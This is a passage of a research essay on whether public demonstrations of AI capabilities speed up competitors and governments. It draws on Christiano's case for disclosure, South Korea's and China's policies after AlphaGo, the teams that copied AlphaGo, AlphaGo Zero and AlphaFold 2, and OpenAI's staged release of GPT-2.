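Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) made the fullest case for disclosure. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. It came out after ChatGPT but responded to the older warnings, which he said their supporters had mostly not set out explicitly. He accepted that better information can speed up AI, either because people who had underestimated the models invest more or because researchers learn what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were still five to ten times larger than this harm.

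The benefits of disclosure come from correcting underestimates of what AI systems can do. A lab that thinks its model is harmless will not pay for the security needed to prevent its theft, and one that thinks its model cannot tell a test from real use will trust tests it should not. In his view, governments respond to what AI systems can visibly do, and public evidence matters more to them than to investors. Disclosure informs outsiders most, because people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities.

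Christiano also doubted that speeding up AI today brings the dangerous systems much closer. When investment is low, extra effort uses up easy improvements that somebody would have made later anyway. He guessed that each day gained now by improving language model agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps) would slow later progress by half a day. His range ran from nothing to 0.9 of a day. Time later is also worth more, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If g is the number of days recovered later for each day lost now, and v is the value of a later day relative to a present one, the acceleration is harmless when

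g × v ≥ 1.

Christiano guessed 0.5 for g, the fraction of a day that comes back, and 2 for v, the value of a later day relative to a present one. With these values, the gain and loss balance. If v is 4 instead, the world gains the equivalent of one present day. If v stays at 2 but g is only 0.2, it loses the equivalent of 0.6 of a day. He was ambivalent about whether the net effect was good or bad, which is consistent with these results.

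Christiano even suggested that training a model like GPT-4 in 2012, for $250m, would have reduced risk. Companies would have found it prohibitively hard to raise their spending much further, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. This reverses the usual worry about early demonstrations, but it holds only where effort brought forward replaces later effort. Christiano notes that the average of g over all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end point forward by exactly a day. He puts software and investment in machine learning above zero, and improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware well below it. By his own reckoning, a demonstration that led companies to build more chip factories would be harmful on balance.

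Christiano's argument only partly fits the showcases before ChatGPT. In 2023 many people were already scaling up as fast as they could, so exciting a few more had little effect, but that was much less true in 2016 or 2020. He also wanted to share information about what models could not do, and showcases are a poor source for that. The selected samples that accompanied GPT-2 could attract a competitor while misleading a government about the system. When ARC Evals reported on GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it described some of its evaluation work but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

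OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since taken a similar position on releases. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) looked back at the argument over GPT-2's weights. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, he considers the fears overblown in hindsight but credits the episode with producing iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. The fears he dismisses were also mainly about misuse, so GPT-2's harmlessness in that respect is no evidence about whether it hurried competitors.

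### Premises that could be checked

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and records of what labs and governments did could narrow them.

| Premise | Who relies on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals doubted the method until they saw the result | The view of GPT-3 that Shevlane reports | Dates and budgets of rivals' projects before the result |
| A leader that moves faster does not extend its lead | Bostrom, on military technology | The lag between each result and the first match by a rival |
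| Published methods bring more labs close to the frontier | Bostrom, on openness | The number of labs near the best result before and after publication |
| Alignment ideas can lead to stronger systems | MIRI | Use of published alignment research in later systems |
| Investment brought forward slows later progress | Christiano | Growth in spending and training compute after an early surge |
| Governments act on public evidence of capability | Christiano | Dated decisions that officials attribute to a demonstration |

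None of the tests can fully separate the effect of publicity from other causes. A rival may start a project the month after a demonstration because its budget year begins then, and officials may cite a famous match to justify a plan they had already drafted. MIRI's premise is even harder to test, because if an organisation keeps its riskiest ideas secret, no one can observe what publishing them would have led to.

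Even perfect records would not settle other disagreements, such as how much a day of preparation now is worth compared with a day later, or whose interests count. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who gives strong priority to people now alive has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, because almost 1 per cent of them die every year.

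## Government plans in South Korea and China after AlphaGo

AlphaGo played its last game against Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016. Two days later South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (about $840m) on AI by 2020, and she credited the match. In China the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI on 20 July 2017, less than eight weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in Wuzhen. Because both decisions are dated and Park gave her reason at the time, they are a more direct test of whether public demonstrations influence governments than predictions by people in AI labs.

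### South Korea's trillion won

Park spoke at a "hastily-arranged meeting", according to The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. She said Korean society was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late", a remark Gizmodo Australia took from a report in the journal *Nature*. Some of the money would go to a new research institute that private companies were to found. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* listed the founders as Samsung, LG Electronics, SKT, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor, each contributing about 3bn won. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the science ministry had promised to pay for the institute's core research projects once it existed.

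Few people have attributed a government decision to a capability demonstration as directly as Park did. Her account may overstate the match's influence, because politicians have an incentive to tie a spending plan to something the whole country has just watched. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the ministry's strategy as a response to soaring public attention. On that reading, the match influenced officials through its effect on voters.

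Korean officials must have built their five-year research programme on earlier work, since two days is too short to design one. On 15 March ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* was already reporting that the government would launch an AI task force and set up AI research institutes. It named a second spur, the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, which had made the "fourth industrial revolution" its main topic. But AlphaGo had won the match by then, so the report cannot show that the plans predated its victory. Kim (2016), in *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, a set of proposals for a national AI policy, is better evidence. Kim, who worked at a state electronics institute, submitted the paper on 15 February, three weeks before the first game. It covered research funding, law, commercialisation and training, so at least one expert close to the government had a national AI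 policy ready to propose.

Gizmodo Australia says the institute was reportedly already being planned and that AlphaGo's win sped up the process considerably. The institute opened in October 2016.

### How much of the money was new

At its 2016 rate of spending, the government would have spent most of the trillion won anyway. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities from the state institute that evaluates Korean research programmes, Lee Dong-wook put public research spending on "intelligent information" at 135.2bn won in 2016. If the trillion includes that year, as the study assumes, 864.8bn won was left for 2017 to 2020, or 216.2bn a year, which is 60 per cent more than in 2016.

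Even the 60 per cent figure overstates the plan's effect, because spending was already set to rise. The study projected from the 2016 budget that spending would total 744.1bn won over the five years without the plan. The announcement therefore added about 256bn won, roughly a quarter of the advertised sum. Over the four remaining years, that is 64bn a year on top of an expected 152bn.

Of Korea's 2016 funding, 47.6bn won went to brain science and only 2.9bn, about 2 per cent of the total, went to machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core technologies, and the study recommended it as one of the main areas for the extra funding.

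It is less clear whether the budget then moved towards machine learning. Lee Dong-wook reports fierce competition for the new grants, with some applicants relabelling existing projects as AI, so part of the extra 256bn may have funded existing work. All of these figures are also budgets and projections, and actual spending may have been lower.

In April 2016 the ministry set aside 100bn won for supercomputers, which FKCCI's *S Korea to invest 100 bln won in supercomputers* also linked to interest in AlphaGo. In May the government added the "intelligence information industry" to its national technology strategy, according to ETNews. In August it chose AI as one of five growth engines and promised 768bn won for a flagship project. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the response. In May 2018 OpenGov Asia reported a larger plan, worth 2.2tn won for AI and running until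 2022, and the South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) earmarked 1.7tn won for data, networks and AI in a single year's budget. By then South Korea had a new president and AI had progressed for three more years, so the AlphaGo match explains less of these later figures.

### What Koreans made of it

Some academics objected at once. A machine-learning professor who asked *Nature* for anonymity regretted that so much of the money was going to industry. The professor thought companies would make useful products but had no real interest in research. Eighteen months later, economist Park Dae-keun said in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" in a country that had paid little attention to it before the match. He thought Korea had trained too few engineers to catch up soon. Computing professor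 Kim Yeoung-hwan saw little change in the technology itself but credited the match with making government, business and the media see that AI mattered.

Assessments at the tenth anniversary of the match are harsher. ZDNet Korea's *이세돌, 韓 AI 출발점됐다* (2026), the first of three articles, describes companies rushing to open AI departments and ministries to draw up AI budgets, and compares the effort to cramming for an exam. According to the article, money went to visible results and applications more than to algorithms, regulations stopped universities from expanding their AI courses quickly, and many of the best graduates went abroad. Companies that had followed the "AlphaGo trend" without a clear use for the technology saw little return on large investments and grew sceptical of AI. If that account is right, the AlphaGo shock may even have slowed adoption in some firms by leading them to buy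 AI products that were not yet any good.

ZDNet Korea's *챗GPT 충격에 깨어난 한국…AI 경쟁 속 질주* (2026) calls the 2016 response temporary. It links the record 9.9tn won AI budget for 2026 to ChatGPT and to R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 2026 budget is about fifty times the yearly amount Park promised, though the two budgets may not cover the same things. The journalists made these judgements with hindsight, and writing about Korea's present ambitions gave them some reason to portray the past as disappointing.

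Governments also made AI plans in 2016 in countries where the match drew less attention. SPRi, a Korean institute for software policy, lists a new Japanese strategy council on AI in April, a Chinese three-year plan in May and American strategy papers in October. Most Americans barely noticed the games in Seoul, according to Kai-Fu Lee in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The officials who drafted the American papers presumably did notice them. Korea might well have had an AI strategy by the end of 2016 without AlphaGo, but it would hardly have had one by 17 March or presented it to the public as a response to a game of Go.

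### China's plan and the "Sputnik moment"

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan was far more ambitious. It aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had a target for the output of the core AI industry, starting at 150bn yuan ($22.5bn) in 2020. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ding (2018) compared the 2020 target with a market researcher's estimate of 15bn yuan for 2017 and concluded that the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years. Because these are targets for company output and not a budget like South Korea's trillion won, there is no headline sum to divide into new and existing funding.

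Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The United States responded to the Soviet satellite by creating a space agency and subsidising science education on a large scale, so the comparison suggests that a rival's public success made the Chinese state do something it would not otherwise have done.

One origin of the claim is a *New York Times* article of July 2017, which drew on two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz pointed out that the article did not name them, and reported their view that the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Other accounts went further. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) announced that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. An article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) said that the games had galvanised the country's politicians into investing, and that the two professors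 had helped shape the plan. Ding relies on the same *Times* article to say that officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. All these accounts therefore depend on two people whom nobody outside the *Times* can identify or question. The professors saw the planning up close and may well have been right, but they may also have liked the idea of their own plan as an answer to a national emergency.

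The phrase's other source is Kai-Fu Lee, an AI expert who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing and whose book made it famous. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the Seoul match, well above the tens of millions that Google reported, and that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. His first-hand account covers the mood among founders, students and investors in Beijing's technology district. He says of the government only that its plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. He also concedes that the excitement fell somewhat short of America's reaction to Sputnik.

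Meng (2023) examined Chinese policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang for *This is China's Sputnik moment*. She finds that international investors and the Chinese state describe AI in similar terms, but that the politics of AI vary with local policy, business conditions and the people involved. Investors raising money and officials seeking budgets both gain from a story of national awakening, so their frequent use of the phrase "Sputnik moment" is only weak evidence that the story is true.

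Firmer evidence that Chinese officials noticed AlphaGo dates from the spring of 2016. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of the year right after the Seoul match. In April, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what AlphaGo's win meant for military command and decision-making. Ding, who reports both facts, calls the match one turning point in China's view of AI. The workshop is evidence that people who advise the armed forces drew lessons from the match, but not that any funding followed.

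### What China had under way already

Ding describes the State Council's plan as formalising work that ministries, cities and companies had already begun, and the dates support his account. He mainly objects to the belief that Chinese AI planning began there.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | China launches "Internet Plus", a programme for internet-based industry | Ding |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
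| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus | Ding |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI | Ding |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI | Ding |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject; the economic planning ministry says it will fund a deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu | Ding, Quartz |
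| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5bn fund for AI | Ding |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases its plan | Ding |

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have started much of China's AI planning, since AI had become a megaproject three months earlier. According to the translation in New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), officials completed the State Council's document on 8 July, only six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, and released it on 20 July. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, reports that experts from across the bureaucracy drafted it. By comparison, some 2,000 people worked on China's long-term science plan of 2006, and scientists were publicly attacking a draft in the autumn of 2004, more than a year before its release. The defeat in Wuzhen could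 have sharpened the wording of the AI plan or hurried its publication. But the government banned Chinese outlets from covering the match, which would be odd if it wanted the event to rally the nation.

The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause, since it left sixteen months for drafting. But AI was already part of Chinese policy through Internet Plus, launched in 2015, as the NZ Herald notes. The three-year plan of May 2016 came two months after the match, but its opening lines, in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022), present it as a way of carrying out the State Council's 2015 instructions. When the government chose its 15 megaprojects that July, it left AI off the list. Perhaps the list was too far advanced to change. Still, AI's addition seven months later looks more like a gradual promotion than an emergency response.

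Triolo and Goodrich (2018) write in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

AlphaGo may still have had an effect, as what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Officials who had considered AI a low priority may have moved it up after watching a program win the game their country invented. Without AlphaGo, the three-year plan might still have come out, but the megaproject might have come a year later or not at all. The published dates are consistent with AlphaGo having had this effect or having had none.

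The new status also doesn't prove new money. Ding expects the AI megaproject to bring substantial grants, but he also reports the cynical view that megaprojects merely repackage programmes that ministries already run. Korean grant applicants did similar repackaging on a smaller scale. A famous demonstration makes "AI" a valuable label, and official totals for AI funding then rise whether or not the research changes.

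### Rival ministries and American documents

Some good explanations for the plan have little to do with Go. Laskai argues in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written a month after the plan's release, that Chinese officials in all likelihood already knew AI was a priority. He interprets the plan partly as an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of the field from other ministries and from the national academies of science and engineering. The division of responsibilities gives this reading some support. The three-year plan of 2016 had assigned four agencies to develop the AI industry, whereas the State Council's plan put a new implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. Those agencies resisted, and by the time the office opened, fifteen government offices had a part in it. Such a struggle could have produced an ambitious national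 plan in 2017 regardless of the match in Wuzhen, although a famous match would have made control of AI more desirable.

Ding thinks the immediate motive was economic. China's government needed higher productivity to meet its growth targets, and several studies had named China as the economy with the most to gain from AI.

Ding also finds that Chinese planners paid close attention to the United States. In 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology, and the Chinese armed forces revised their modernisation plans to put more money into AI. The first of the Obama administration's three AI reports, in October 2016, coincided with another large rise in Baidu searches, and analysts have noticed similarities between the reports and the State Council's plan. Researchers at the technology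 company Tencent and at a government institute said outright in a book that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy. Ding warns that Americans may be too ready to see their own influence here. Even so, another government's strategy is a more natural model for a national plan than a Go match is, because drafters can borrow its headings and priorities.

The influence of AlphaGo on Beijing is hard to separate from that of Washington's reports, because AlphaGo belonged to an American company, and its victories and the reports conveyed roughly the same message within a few months. Minutes of the drafting meetings might show how much each mattered, if they ever became public. South Korea's case is simpler because its president publicly stated her reason two days after the match, seven months before the first American report.

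### How Washington heard the plan

South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* acknowledged that the plan's release two months after Ke Jie's defeat might be a coincidence. It added that people had since begun to call the plan a new Sputnik moment, this time for Washington. John Kerry, US secretary of state under Obama, later said at a technology conference in Paris that AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie "lit a fire under China", and that the announcement that followed alarmed the United States in turn.

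The first step in Kerry's argument is doubtful, given how much China had decided before Ke Jie's match. He has more authority on the second, having recently served in the American government, although he had left office by the time the plan appeared. He said that China would probably have been smarter to pursue the goal without declaring it, because the declaration "was heard in Washington and elsewhere". The plan caused alarm even though it demonstrated no working system and Laskai found few concrete measures in it.

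## Teams that copied AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Engineers responded to AlphaGo faster than governments did, and with far less money. DeepMind announced the program on 27 January 2016, publishing a paper on its method and reporting that it had beaten the professional player Fan Hui 5–0. The next day, a vice-president of the Chinese internet company Tencent asked one of his managers whether he could build a Go program. Several of the teams that followed said they wanted to match or repeat DeepMind's work, so their motives are easier to establish than those behind the Chinese government's AI plan.

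### Go programs after the first AlphaGo paper

Facebook was already working on Go when DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Two months earlier, Tian and Zhu (2015) had described a program called Darkforest in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. They had been developing it since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Darkforest's neural network predicted promising moves, as AlphaGo's policy network did, and it extended a network that other researchers had published earlier in 2015. With a search added, Darkforest ranked 5 dan on the online server KGS, which is strong amateur play. Fortune (2016) reported on the day of the announcement that Facebook had been "racing to master the art of Go" with a single researcher. Neural-network Go programs were therefore already being developed independently of AlphaGo. But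 Darkforest had no value network to judge positions, as Tian pointed out, and it was well short of professional strength.

In Japan, the developer of the established Go program Zen lacked the means to add deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and asked the company Dwango for help. They launched the DeepZenGo project on 1 March 2016, according to fabcross for エンジニア's *Zenに関するおすすめ記事*. In *Deep Zen Go*, forum user pookpooi shared a translated report of the press conference, where the team said it aimed to beat AlphaGo within six months to a year. The team estimated that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than Zen, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 95 per cent of games. It expected to gain 400 points by improving pattern recognition and 200 from other changes, enough to close the gap if AlphaGo did not improve.

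DeepZenGo ranked first on KGS at 9 dan by September 2016, according to *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016), an announcement by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association. In November it lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun, who was widely considered the world's best player in the 1980s and, according to the European Go Federation's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*, still played at a top professional level. A user in the forum thread *Zen team to hold press conference November 9* (2016) put the cost of the match computer at $15,000 or more.

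Liu Yongsheng, the Tencent manager who had received the message, told Synced (2017) that the design of the company's program, Fine Art, "more or less follows" DeepMind's January 2016 paper, with some improvements of Tencent's own. Liu had no clear idea of how Go programs worked at first and spent his New Year holiday reading about them. His first demo, on 4 March 2016, played like an intermediate amateur. Tencent formally launched the project at the end of that month, and Fine Art beat its first professional on 23 August. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90 per cent of its online games against national and world champions. In March it won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, beating DeepZenGo in the final.

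Both projects were under way before AlphaGo began playing Lee Sedol on 9 March, so the match that prompted South Korea's president to act cannot have started either of them, though it may have helped Fine Art win formal approval. Quartz, however, dates the start of Tencent's work to March, around the time of the match. The January announcement is the more likely trigger for both projects, but it included a result and a method, and the dates don't establish which one motivated the engineers.

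Tencent's motive is also less explicit than DeepZenGo's. The vice-president's messages, as Synced relates them, do not mention AlphaGo, so the link between AlphaGo and Tencent's project is inferred from the timing and the borrowed design. Tencent had other reasons to want a Go program, since it ran one of China's largest online Go platforms and the vice-president was a good amateur player. Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017) mentions Tencent's rivalry with Baidu and Alibaba and the government's call for AI products.

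AlphaGo's success could discourage competitors as well as encourage them, as the models of research races predict. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the French program Crazy Stone, began a deep-learning version and spent heavily on graphics cards, but did not expect to catch up. He estimated that AlphaGo's hardware cost $1m. He also observed that DeepMind's paper described only what had worked, and that the company had probably paid for many failed experiments too. The expense of those experiments could discourage a lone programmer from repeating the research, but anyone copying the published method could skip them.

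### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's lead soon grew again. TechNode (2017) reported that an improved AlphaGo had won 60 games and lost none by 5 January 2017, more than four months before the Wuzhen match. After Wuzhen, according to the American Go Association, Hassabis rated Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan level.

On 18 October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself, and *Nature* published its method. Two days later Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer who had already written the Go program Leela, proposed that volunteers repeat the training on their own computers. In a mailing-list post, *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), he guessed that 10 people would join, or 80 with luck, and that the work would take 20 to 170 years. "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100", he wrote. Within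 days he had published the program, Leela Zero. Its release notes, quoted on a Go forum in *Leela-zero project* (Isla, 2017), announced "a public, distributed effort to repeat the work".

Far more people joined Leela Zero than Pascutto had hoped. Volunteers began contributing on 10 November, and about 500 connected on a typical day, according to Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. Pascutto had estimated that the full training run would take 1,700 years on his own hardware. Five hundred similar machines would still have needed more than three years, but after four months Leela Zero was beating strong professionals, though it still made some amateurish mistakes.

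Pascutto called the program a "fairly faithful" version of the one in the paper. He barely played Go himself but wanted to make the result useful to people who did. He copied DeepMind's program partly because the company had withheld it, leaving those players "only a few games to study".

In May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which *Learning to Play* describes as a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. It was part of a games research toolkit that also included Darkforest, Facebook's earlier Go program, so AlphaGo Zero gave Facebook a better method for a problem it had already worked on. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), training took two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo beat top human players 20–0, and the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* records 980 wins and 18 losses against Leela Zero.

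Facebook gave away the trained weights too, and other copies then used them to improve. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on another open-source program, KataGo, says that Leela Zero learned partly from data that ELF's networks had produced. It calculates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF. KataGo's developer worked at the trading firm Jane Street and wrote on the firm's blog that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's version for several games, had motivated him to start the project in his own time. Tencent also published PhoenixGo, a program based on AlphaGo Zero's design, with trained weights.

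Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, claim that attempts to replicate AlphaGo "really went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero. Fine Art and DeepZenGo contradict this, unless the claim covers only open projects. They explain that the first AlphaGo learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong players, which outsiders struggled to collect, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed none. Tencent had its own Go platform, so it was better placed than most to collect such games. Tanksley and Wunsch also note that DeepMind published neither source code nor trained weights for AlphaZero, and that releasing both would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Volunteers had to fill some gaps with assumptions when they built a chess version of Leela in late 2017. The program beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and was level with the best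 conventional chess programs by February 2019.

### A protein predictor built from an outline

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. CASP is a contest, held every two years, to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind won in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, and AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest, CASP14, by a much larger margin. DeepMind then described the system only in outline at the conference.

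David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second, set out to see how much of that accuracy it could reach. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, write that they were "intrigued by the DeepMind results", and that the contest had raised the question of whether anyone outside a leading AI company could match them. They list five features that DeepMind had disclosed:

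- The network starts from the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up side by side, instead of statistics calculated from them.
- A mechanism called attention connects amino acids that lie far apart on the chain.
- Information passes back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of the distances between amino acids.
- A further component adjusts the positions of the atoms directly.
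- Training corrects the whole network at once, from the finished shape back to the input sequence.

The list did not include how to connect the parts, so Baek and colleagues tried different combinations of the five features and many ways of passing information between the parts. The resulting two-track network did considerably better than their CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for positions in space, so that the network could revise sequence, distances and shape together. The result, RoseTTAFold, was only a partial copy of AlphaFold 2, which, as they understood it, worked on the shape after it had finished with the sequence and distances.

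RoseTTAFold entered a continuous blind test of prediction servers on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after CASP14. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other server in the comparison on 69 medium and hard proteins. When the laboratory ran it on the CASP14 proteins after the contest, it clearly outperformed the laboratory's own second-placed entry but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited computer memory, differences in design and the amount of computation used for each prediction may explain the gap. DeepMind had reported using several graphics processors for days on a single protein. For a protein of under 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half of database searches, then about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Its predictions were accurate enough to help solve four crystal structures that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

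Both teams published in July 2021, but DeepMind had probably begun its paper before RoseTTAFold's first public results in May, since a paper like that takes months to write and review. Competition could still have affected the publication date, or the decision to release code and weights with the paper, but the matching dates don't show whether it did. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins*, a review, claims that RoseTTAFold's ability to model groups of proteins led DeepMind to release AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for that purpose. The review is an unreliable source for this, because the same passage wrongly states that RoseTTAFold modified AlphaFold 2's code, whereas Baek and colleagues developed RoseTTAFold "in the absence of a published method".

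### How long copying took

The table counts each lag from the disclosure that the copy followed.

| Copy | What DeepMind had disclosed | Work began | Evidence of strength | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZenGo | AlphaGo's result and method | By 1 March 2016 | First place on KGS, September 2016 | About 8 months |
| Fine Art | AlphaGo's result and method | 28 January 2016 | About 90% wins against champions, from February 2017 | 12½ months |
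| Leela Zero | AlphaGo Zero's result and method | 20 October 2017 | Wins over strong professionals, about March 2018 | About 5 months; over a year to the top level |
| ELF OpenGo | AlphaGo Zero's result and method | After 18 October 2017 | 20–0 against top players, by May 2018 | About 6½ months |
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2's result and an outline | After 30 November 2020 | Ahead of other servers from May 2021, but behind AlphaFold 2 | 5½ months |

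By these figures, having a full paper did not make imitators faster, since RoseTTAFold took about as long as ELF OpenGo. But the Baker laboratory, which built RoseTTAFold, was already second in the world at predicting protein structures, and RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The Go teams could not tell how close they came to AlphaGo, because DeepMind kept it out of computer tournaments. They could test their programs only against people and one another.

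The improved AlphaGo offers a better comparison because for more than nine months in 2017 outsiders knew its results but not its method. Fine Art was the strongest known rival. A program that wins 90 per cent of its games has about a 1 in 550 chance of winning 60 in a row, so on that rough measure Fine Art was still well behind. ELF OpenGo began beating top players every time less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, which suggests that knowing the method mattered a good deal. However, part of the gain came from the new design, which meant imitators didn't have to find human games, and part came from Facebook's 2,000 processors.

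### Small teams and a fixed target

There is strong evidence that these demonstrations caused imitation. Developers of DeepZenGo, Leela Zero, KataGo and RoseTTAFold all named DeepMind's work as their reason or goal. Pascutto started within two days, and the copies reproduced specific parts of DeepMind's designs. Some of these people would have built neural-network programs anyway, as Darkforest shows, but it is very unlikely that they would have built these programs when they did. Failed attempts are harder to count, because teams that gave up on copying AlphaGo had little reason to announce it.

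These projects are not evidence that a demonstration can move large sums of money. Fine Art had a team of 13, in a laboratory that Tencent founded in 2016 and that employed more than 250 scientists and engineers by 2017. If AlphaGo had prompted Tencent to found the laboratory, the effect would have been about twenty times larger than Fine Art alone, but Liu's account gives no evidence that it did. ELF OpenGo used the most hardware, about 670,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would have cost about $1.3m, less than 1/600 of what South Korea had promised.

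Progress was also unusually easy to measure. A Go program either wins or loses, and blind tests score protein predictions against measured shapes, so a small team could tell each week whether it was getting closer and stop when it had done enough. Dwango's team stopped two years after launching DeepZenGo, which played a series of retirement games (macelee, 2018, in *DeepZenGo to retire?*) in the spring of 2018 and lost the first.

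## GPT-2, a partly withheld model, and the copies it drew

Pascutto copied AlphaGo Zero partly because DeepMind had kept the program to itself. OpenAI went further with GPT-2 in February 2019 by withholding the full model and publicly citing fear of misuse. By the end of September, at least five other groups had trained language models of similar size or larger. Shevlane interviewed several of the people responsible, as well as members of OpenAI, and recorded their reasons.

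### Misuse and a new norm

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it published a paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training text and the training code. OpenAI listed the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It promised only to discuss the matter again in six months, and first described its policy as a staged release in May.

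The worry about misuse came from staff who had tried the model. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered telling people that the lab had something like "deep fakes for text" and asking whether they should worry. Some told him not to release it before the November 2018 US midterm elections. That winter he generated false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed at how good they had become.

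Cameron also described a "symbolic" aim. OpenAI expected AI to become much more dangerous within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to pausing before they published. Several of its staff had helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that discussed whether labs should sometimes delay publication, and GPT-2 was a chance to try doing so.

OpenAI meant its decision to encourage caution, but it was also partly responding to a competitor's progress. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google was close behind and would release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to set the terms of the discussion first. A staged release also made sense only while nobody else had published a comparable model.

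The table shows how OpenAI's releases in 2019 alternated with other developers'.

| Date in 2019 | Model | Number of weights | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, smallest version (OpenAI) | 124 million | Weights |
| May | GPT-2, second version (OpenAI) | 355 million | Weights |
| Late May | Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Up to about 1.5 billion | Training code, smaller models and detectors; largest model in September |
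| June | Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | An announcement, but not the model |
| August | Megatron (NVIDIA) | 8.3 billion | Training code, but not the weights |
| 20 August | GPT-2, third version (OpenAI) | 774 million | Weights |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 (two students at Brown University) | 1.5 billion | Weights |
| September | CTRL (Salesforce) | 1.6 billion | Weights |
| 5 November | GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | Weights |

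### Researchers who wanted access

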